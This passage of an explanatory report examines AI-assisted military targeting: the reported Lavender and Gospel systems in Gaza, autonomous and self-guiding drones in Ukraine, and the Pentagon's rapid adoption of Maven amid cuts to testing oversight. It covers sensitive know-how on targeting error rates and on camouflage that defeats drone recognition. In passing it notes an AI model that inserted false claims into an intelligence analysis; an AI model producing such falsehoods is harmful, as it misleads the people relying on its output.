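| Kunduz | Recognition error, mainly by people | Targeting system pointed to an empty field | Compare the coordinates with the no-strike list |
| Kabul | Inference error | None in Crootof's account | Test an innocent explanation |

The Vincennes and Kunduz cases best support the argument that machines should help because people make so many mistakes. Simple alarms, without modern AI, could have alerted the Vincennes's captain that the aircraft was climbing and warned headquarters that a gunship was about to attack a protected site in Kunduz. In both cases, the correct information was already in a military system, and an exhausted or hurried person failed to use it.

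This argument does not extend to the Belgrade bombing, because an automatic check against the same databases would also have approved the target. With Patriot, the machine made the first mistake, and trusting it more would have made matters worse.

Crootof argues, by contrast, that AI lets bad data produce bad results with unprecedented speed and scale. The Patriot case supports part of this argument. The same broad definition of a missile could mislead any battery that used it, and automatic mode turned an ambiguous order into a launch. But false assumptions also spread without much automation. In Kunduz they were passed on by radio, and in Belgrade they went uncorrected through about three weeks of human review. The slow process in the Belgrade case did give one officer who had doubts time to make a telephone call, which he would not have had if staff had built and approved the list in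 an afternoon.

None of this shows how often people or machines choose the wrong target, because inquiries start from known failures. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, but that is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, not of all strikes.

Hamre's testimony comes closer to giving an error rate. The embassy was the only known misidentification during target development among more than 900 targets in the Yugoslav campaign, or about 0.1 per cent. But Hamre also counted three other cases in which people had identified the wrong target, and 14 cases of unintended damage whose cause was still unknown. If all of those were wrong targets, the total would be 18, or about 2 per cent. At those rates, a list of 1,000 targets would contain between one and 20 mistakes. Some mistakes may also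 have gone unnoticed, since few wrongly bombed buildings belong to a foreign government that would protest.

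## What is known about AI targeting in Gaza and Ukraine?

No government has published a count of wrong targets in Gaza or Ukraine like the one Hamre gave Congress for Yugoslavia. Outsiders depend on accounts from anonymous officers, drone makers and pilots, and on the wreckage of crashed aircraft. In Gaza, the dispute is about software that helped build target lists for people to approve. In Ukraine, it is mostly about onboard drone software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact.

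### How Lavender reportedly scored people

Lavender is the reported name of an Israeli program that rated how likely individuals in Gaza were to be militants. Most public knowledge of it comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The investigation's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

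The officers said that the military changed its policy after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In earlier wars, it had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers had to assemble evidence on each one. After the attack, it treated every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target. Officers could investigate a few dozen commanders individually, but not tens of thousands of junior members.

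Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not mention Lavender, so the system's inputs may have been different. If they were similar, the war would have raised civilians' scores, because people who flee bombing change addresses and lose their phones.

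Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a lecture in which Unit 8200's head of data science described either Lavender or a closely related tool. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which the training data contain some confirmed militants and a much larger group of people of unconfirmed status, including both civilians and undiscovered militants. When the software gives someone in the larger group a high score, nobody can tell from the data alone whether that person is a militant or the software has made a mistake. The method can produce leads, but somebody has to investigate each one.

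### From a score to a strike

Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the number of people marked kept changing with this threshold. Staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

According to the officers, the only identity check required for a junior target was to confirm that the person was a man, which an officer could do by listening to the person's voice. The military assumed that the armed wings had no women. Names then went into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The air force could bomb the house once there was an estimate of how many civilians would die.

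A correct score could still lead to the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the voice check would miss the mistake if the new user was a man. Some strikes also hit homes when the target was elsewhere, because nobody had confirmed his location in real time.

The estimates of civilian deaths may have relied on old data too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found planning data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. Its population figures matched a census about ten years old. It is unclear how much planners relied on these figures. By then the war had displaced most of Gaza's people, so even a recent census would have been a poor guide to who was in a house.

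### The Gospel and its targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said that the Gospel combines more data than tens of thousands of officers could process, and that its suggested targets include the homes of suspected militants. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns the same way as Lavender, but less is known about the Gospel, and it is unclear whether it scores buildings.

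Published figures for the Gospel, an AI system Israel uses to find targets in Gaza, describe its output. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said Israel once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the Gospel produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The military claims the system reduces civilian casualties, while critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call the system unproven at best.

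Much of the destruction had causes other than misidentification. The Israeli military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that such a building might contain one Hamas office, and that the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Even if software identified that office correctly, the strike would still destroy everyone else's home. Correct identification also wouldn't prevent the deaths that commanders accepted in advance when they bombed a militant's house.

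### Where the best-known figures come from

| Claim about the first weeks of the war | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | The peak total, which varied with the threshold |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were not militants | Officers who described an internal check | A manual review of several hundred names |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target | B. | His own work |
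| Commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers | Limits in force at the time |

Most of the 37,000 people marked must have survived the first six weeks of the war, because Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths from all Israeli attacks in that period. The officers also disagreed about the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the military approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

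The 10 per cent error rate, equivalent to a precision of 90 per cent, has a better basis than most numbers about targeting AI because officers reportedly checked a random sample by hand. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of sampling error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 people. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, similarly infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified.

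That inference assumes that the threshold did not change after the check. Suppose Lavender first marked 20,000 people, of whom 90 per cent were militants, and officers then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, of whom only 70 per cent were. The list would wrongly include 7,100 people, or 19 per cent of the total, even though the original check was accurate.

### What counts as a militant

The error rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. In a hypothetical list of 100 marked people, 70 are fighters, 20 are police officers and civil defence workers employed by the Hamas-run government, and 10 have no link to Hamas. The list is 90 per cent correct if any Hamas affiliation counts, but 70 per cent correct if only fighters count. At those rates, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 or 11,100 mistakes, respectively.

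These proportions are invented, but the real internal check was also ambiguous. According to +972 Magazine, it measured "affiliation with Hamas". B. said whenever the military used a broader definition, the software began to flag police and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on data about such people will flag others with similar communication patterns, many of them civilians. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have marked these results as correct.

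The length of Lavender's list also suggests a broad definition of a militant. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, it contained 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference only if Lavender had found nearly every Hamas member. More probably, the estimate was too low, the definition was broad or the 90 per cent figure did not apply to the whole list.

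### Israel's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

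The IDF's first denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, whose speaker described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The speaker also said that people make the final decisions, which fits the rest of the IDF's statement. That part of the statement mostly describes the rules, while the officers described what staff did under pressure. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders let staff treat the 20-second check as the independent verification.

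Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly". Another argued that an army at war does not have time to investigate each junior militant. The testimony is more credible because people who approved of the shortcuts also described them, but six people cannot speak for the whole military. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

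In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and some of the other dead may have been fighters whom Israel had not named. Even an exact count of civilian deaths would not show how many were people Israel had misidentified as fighters and how many were bystanders whose deaths commanders had accepted.

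*Black Box Warfare* reports 2026 experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. This seems to contradict the officers, but participants in the experiments were free to say no. According to +972 Magazine's sources, superiors expected staff to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, so even a sceptical officer could have approved the same strikes.

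### How a drone follows a target without its pilot

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack if jamming cuts that link. The pilot flies the drone using video from its camera, finds a target and marks it. The software stores an image of the marked object, searches for it in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, both countries had begun to focus more on this technology by mid-2023.

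The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its self-guiding drone for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company says the software controls the last 500 metres of the flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone.

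With this kind of guidance, a person has chosen the object, and the main risk is that the software loses it and follows something similar nearby. People choose only the area and the classes of object for an autonomous weapon to attack, so any detection error could lead to a strike.

The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply lorries, can reportedly flag objects for an operator to choose from before it attacks. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in November 2025 that his drone's software had been trained on cars and motorcycles. When he marked a point from a few kilometres away, the software adjusted the drone's aim to the car. This helps when the pilot's mark is imprecise, but on a crowded road the software could also move the aim from the vehicle the pilot meant to the one it recognises best.

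### What pilots and makers report

Mex said he could not have hit one recent target, about 20 kilometres away, without the guidance. Reuters said the target appeared to be a Russian tank. Industry figures told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

Camouflage is the most common complaint about automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. On the Russian side, Life.ru reported in November 2026, drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that software can recognise a vehicle, while an experienced pilot can work out from indirect signs where one is hidden. Both men make drones and have a commercial reason to praise automation, so their doubts carry some weight.

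Maksym Savanevskyi, a Ukrainian specialist in drone autonomy, disagrees, and told LB.ua in October 2026 that good detection software recognises objects much better than people do. He may be thinking of objects in plain view, which software can recognise very well, whereas Matviyuk and Kuzyakin were talking about hidden ones. None of the three gave test results. Savanevskyi also pointed out that nine dummy vehicles parked beside a real one would cause a human pilot the same difficulty.

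Russian crews have begun painting zebra stripes on lorries to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a person would easily recognise the painted lorries but a detector would need retraining on thousands of new images. By then the crews could have changed the pattern. Retraining also carries a risk for civilians, who use the same roads where Ukraine looks for targets, because a detector that learns to ignore paint and markings has fewer features left to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned that software trained on military buses must not label school buses as military.

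Soldiers are harder to classify than vehicles. The Ukrainian firm DevDroid makes machine guns that automatically detect and follow people but do not fire automatically. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the firm's representative says the software might confuse Ukrainian and Russian soldiers, who may wear the same uniform. Software that cannot reliably tell the two sides apart is also unlikely to recognise a civilian in dark clothing.

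### Drones that choose their own targets

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. That finding is now out of date. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the wreckage with Ukrainian specialists. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software then selected the final target.

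The physical evidence from one Russian drone strike in Ukraine is unusually good. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators recovered a small commercial Nvidia computer. Its data were unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, which reportedly included propane tanks.

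The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its way to the target and exploded above people sheltering below. The three people died because of that collision, not because software mistook them for soldiers. People had told the software to look for propane tanks, so recognising one at a petrol station would not have been an error. Savanevskyi, however, said that such drones are trained to hit any moving object and that Russia does not care whether it is civilian. On either account, people chose what the drones would attack. In Zaporizhzhia, plastic sheets now stand at odd angles around the city's propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

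Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested one against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. That assurance is too broad unless "authorises" includes launching a drone to search for its own target.

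An earlier case from Libya is much less certain. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's recognised government had used drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets reported this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people. But the panel did not clearly attribute any death to a Kargu-2 acting by itself, and it published no code or flight data showing which mode the drone had used. The manufacturer said that an operator must choose the target. A drone that can search for targets may also fly under a pilot's control, so evidence that someone used a Kargu-2 does not show that the drone chose whom to attack.

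### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' testimony from Gaza | How staff applied the rules | Six anonymous people, mostly on the first weeks |
| Claims by makers and governments | Which functions exist and how widely forces use them | The source chooses what to disclose |
| Interviews with pilots | When guidance helps and when it fails | A few remembered attacks, often successful ones |
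| Wreckage | Hardware, radio equipment and programmed target classes | Only drones that investigators recover, usually the enemy's |

Claims about scale are the easiest to find. Ukraine's defence ministry says in *Smart weapons* that its forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. Savanevskyi, citing Brave1, said the use of drones with some autonomy had grown tenfold in six months. This growth suggests that units find the drones useful, but they can order more because the drones hit often, without knowing how many of those hits were on the wrong target.

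None of this evidence shows how often AI led an armed force to mistake a civilian for a fighter and attack them, or whether people working without AI would have made more or fewer mistakes. Drone pilots can rarely inspect a vehicle they have hit 20 kilometres away, and when a strike in Gaza kills an unknown man, there may be nobody left who can prove to the military who he was. To calculate an error rate, investigators would need a random sample of strikes, including ones nobody had questioned, and independent evidence of what each target was. The check of several hundred Lavender names came closest, but Israel has not published it, and the officers did it before the strikes, using their own intelligence.

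## Why are armed forces adopting AI so quickly, and is it too soon?

Armed forces have expanded their use of AI without waiting to learn its error rate. Their reasons are easiest to trace in the United States, where officials have set them out in memos, speeches and budget requests. Several of these reasons are sound, but they justify narrower uses of AI than officials have approved.

### Too much data, and the belief that speed wins

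The oldest reason for adopting AI is that sensors collect more data than people can review, a problem that dates back to Project Maven's first work on drone footage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the same reason during the Iran war, saying AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" (quoted in Klare).

The problem is real, and software that combines data helps solve it. But the note that might have saved the school in Minab was in a tool that nobody had connected to the target database. That is a reason to connect more sources, and it has no bearing on how fast officers should approve targets.

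Cooper added that AI let commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. US policy is also based on the belief that the faster side wins. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted an "AI-first" strategy and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system may do something other than what its users intend.

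Cooper was talking about decisions in battle, but the memo is mainly about how fast the Pentagon adopts and updates software. A force could update its software every month and still spend two days on each fixed target.

The war with Iran tested the belief in battlefield speed. By a White House count that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that a force can strike most of its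 list and still not get the result it wanted, but it doesn't show that speed is worthless, because a slower campaign might have gone worse.

### Rivals and jammed drones

The January memo describes military AI as a race, but it names no rival, and its unclassified text gives no evidence about what China or Russia can do. It says the United States already leads and American companies are setting the pace. A country that leads can take some time to test, so the memo's own account weakens its case for moving quickly.

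Better evidence of rivalry comes from the battlefield and from US war planning. Russia has used drones that select their own final targets, and American planners want software that can recognise Chinese warships from drone boats. These are good reasons to develop such systems and practise against them, but an armed force can't judge from them how much testing it can safely skip, especially in a war with Iran, where neither Russia nor China was the opponent.

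Jamming is the most concrete pressure to adopt AI, because in Ukraine a drone that cannot finish an attack without its pilot is often wasted. This is a reason to use software that keeps tracking an object a person has already chosen. It is a much weaker reason to use drones that search for their own targets, and almost no reason to use software at headquarters that ranks buildings as potential targets.

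### What the "AI-first" strategy rewards

The memo launched seven projects, with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration of each within six months. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to give the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.

The memo also directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to track how quickly projects deploy their systems. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memo lists testing and certification among "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

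These rules give managers a strong reason to deploy early but little reason to look for mistakes. "Mission impact" could include strikes on the wrong target only if someone defines it that way. The memo sets no equivalent monthly measure for errors.

It also wants the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Whether 30 days gives testers enough time depends on what test data they already have. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, of which 100 were military, software needed a false-positive rate of about 0.05 per cent for 95 per cent of the buildings it flagged to be military. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new model is that good, testers would have to run it on about 6,000 images of civilian buildings without a false alarm. They could do this in an afternoon if they already had a labelled collection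 from the right country, season and sensor, but they could hardly build one in a month. A language model that summarises reports is also harder to score than software that detects buildings.

### Maven becomes permanent

Maven had spread well before the memo. In May 2024, Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five major US commands. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, that year's contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. (A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so actual spending could be lower.)

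On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told senior leaders that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings stable, long-term funding and makes it easier for every service to adopt the system. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by September, staff were also using Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting. Pausing the system after a mistake becomes harder as more offices depend on it.

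Feinberg sent his letter nine days after the strike on the school in Minab, so the Pentagon committed itself to Maven before its investigators had reported what part the software played. The commitment may still have been right, since officers had years of experience with Maven by then.

Suppliers gain from this growth and argue for it. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, urged Congress to spend more on Maven. Palantir has a deal with the US Army worth up to $10 billion and employs several former senior officers. In the other direction, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, and part of his team came from the private sector, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Such people bring skills the military lacks, but they may find it hard to judge a past or future employer's product impartially.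 No public evidence shows that any of these moves changed a decision about targeting software.

Budget totals are a poor guide to AI funding. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was its first with a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, at $13.4 billion. But MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that only $200 million of that, about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation. The line also covered aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels.

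### Measuring success by targets struck

The White House broke its April total into categories, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, and said all the targets were legitimate. By then, US investigators had preliminarily found that an American missile hit the school.

A count of targets struck goes up by one whether the building was a missile depot or a school. Commanders whose superiors judge them by this count have a reason to keep their target lists long, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did in Gaza. Feldstein told O'Connor that a focus on outputs had come at the expense of strategy. The share of struck sites that matched their target records would be a more useful figure. To calculate it, analysts would have to examine a sample of struck sites, including ones nobody had complained about.

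### What happened to the checks

After the mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, while staff were still putting it into practice. More than a dozen current and former security staff described related changes, such as letting less senior officials authorise lethal force and allowing more categories of target.

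Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of them had a stake in the programme. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist whom Allam interviewed, had been a senior adviser to it. Their claim is plausible for US operations as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the programme would have saved the school in Minab.

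The Pentagon also cut its independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law did not require. Defense News reported that the order cut more than half of the staff and that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

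The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025, and 90 later came off it, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Two other findings are more worrying for AI. The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. And in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. The office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. *Weapon Systems Testing*, from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, raises the question of whether oversight of fast-track programmes needs an explicit legal requirement.

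The Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. Their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) cites a news report that the testing office's budget was cut by 80 per cent. Classified reports may still reach Congress and commanders, but outside experts can no longer look up which weapons failed their tests. Pentagon staff also now use AI to help write the reports that the law requires them to send to Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Those reports rose in number from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

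On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI, which include testing systems and monitoring them in use. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks, which is arguably a good sign because it means the teams had looked for them. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are.

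The division that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, or about one person for every 100 projects, and GAO doubted it would fill the rest. A council where different parts of the Pentagon discussed responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his preference for speed cannot explain all of the neglect. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

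Even if the posts were filled, the division would still lack independence. It belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which took over responsibility for Maven under Feinberg's order and must report monthly on how fast projects are deployed. In 2025 the Pentagon placed that office under its research and engineering chief, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Anyone in the division who wanted to delay a system would have to ask superiors whose job is to speed up deployment.

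### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 7 January as the deadline for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Despite the command's name, many of those systems could still have human pilots.

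A new command of this kind needs a law, and its prospects in Congress have worsened. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command. But by early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the final bill as "tenuous".

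The command's funding is also in doubt. Myers (2026) explained in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the Pentagon planned to start the command with funds from a separate budget bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the $350 billion version of that bill "is not going to happen". He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence had a better chance, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

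According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. That could give the project a headquarters and a staff, but not the full authority of a combatant command. The milestones Vincent lists concern guidance, robotics careers, purchasing powers and the commander. None concerns testing, though the list may be incomplete.

### When is adoption premature?

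"Too soon" needs a definition that can be checked. A reasonable one is that an armed force adopts a system too soon if it relies on the system before testers know the error rate in the conditions of use, before users know what the system does not check, or before independent reviewers are in place. The table applies this definition to Maven as Central Command used it in February 2026.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
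|---|---|---|
| Known error rate in the conditions of use | The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024 and come from other settings | Not publicly shown |
| Users know what the system does not check | Inquiry officials said some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | No, for those staff |
| Independent review is staffed | One person left on the civilian-harm team, whom planners did not involve | No |

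The Pentagon may have secret accuracy figures, so the conclusion about error rates could change. The evidence on what users believed comes from anonymous officials, but it fits a wider concern. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and they can't do that without knowing what the machine has left unchecked. Language models make this harder because they can state falsehoods fluently. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report of an intelligence analysis that contained false claims from an AI model even though a person had written it.

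By this definition, Central Command was premature in relying on Maven to help produce a first-day strike list. Some other uses of Maven are not premature. The military doesn't need to know the software's error rate for target recognition to use it to put reports on one map, and an analyst who checks every box the software draws around a suspected launcher relies on it very little.

One objection is that human targeting would fail the test too. The military has no reliable error rate for its analysts either, and people chose the wrong target in Belgrade and Kunduz. This is a strong reason to compare analysts with the software. Testers could give both the same set of sites, including some with deliberately outdated records, and count the mistakes each makes alone and together. If the software made fewer, it would be wrong to wait for a perfect score. But the comparison would need staff, and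 the Pentagon has cut the office best placed to run it.

### Does waiting cost lives?

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that delay also kills people. This is persuasive in Ukraine, where a unit without jam-resistant drones may lose soldiers to a vehicle it failed to hit. Better recognition software might also save civilians, such as the shepherd whom Maven detected much faster than an analyst had.

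The reply is weaker for the opening of the Iran war, because the United States chose the date. It also depends on checking being slow, when the missing checks would often have been quick. If analysts had spent 20 minutes on each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days, the work would have taken about 4,300 hours, or roughly 14 people working eight hours every day. The load would have been uneven, moving targets could not have waited, and trained analysts are scarce. Even so, that is a small staff for a system with a $1.3 billion contract. GAO also warned that gaps in the Pentagon's responsible-AI staffing could slow the fielding of AI, because teams waste time on problems that others have already solved.

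### Does war improve the systems?

Another reply is that systems improve only when people use them in real operations, and there is good evidence for this. Maven's detection scores in Ukraine began to recover after developers retrained the software on images from the war. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to re-examine old intelligence, which no laboratory test had prompted it to do. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

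But experience corrects only the mistakes that somebody finds and reports. A crew usually learns soon enough that its detector has missed a tank, but a missile strike on the wrong building is recorded on the target list as a success unless someone goes back to look. Lewis similarly said that a military cannot tell whether AI is making things better or worse without assessing the effects of its operations. Patriot crews went to war in 2003 without training on the system's misclassifications, even though it had been in service for years and earlier tests had revealed them.

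The Pentagon's recent record on learning lessons is poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) called on federal agencies in April to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. According to Executive Gov, the report named the Pentagon among the agencies whose own policies hinder this. If CNN's sources are right, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the lessons of Minab.

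## Can AI help prevent mistaken strikes?

Central Command changed some of its procedures after Minab and now uses AI to look for reasons not to strike a target. The idea is reasonable. Albergotti argued in March that AI can take in far more information than a human-led system, and that a deeper look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. Most of the facts officers missed were public. But software would have to find such facts reliably, and somebody would have to act on them.

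### Four checks on a former barracks

Suppose that a target record from 2012 calls a building a barracks, and that a primary school moved in four years later.

One check uses software to line up old and new satellite images and mark the areas that differ. At the Minab school, it might mark a new wall, a second gate and paint on the yard. It would also mark shadows, parked lorries and dry grass, so a person or another program has to decide which changes matter. The result depends on the age of the older image. The imagery behind the Minab strike was reportedly seven years old, and the school's walls were already up when it was taken. Comparing it with an image from 2026 might have shown little change, while using one from 2013 as the older image would have shown a great deal.

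Another check is to look up the building's coordinates in public sources. The Minab school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically checks targets against services such as Google Maps and passes anomalies to a person.

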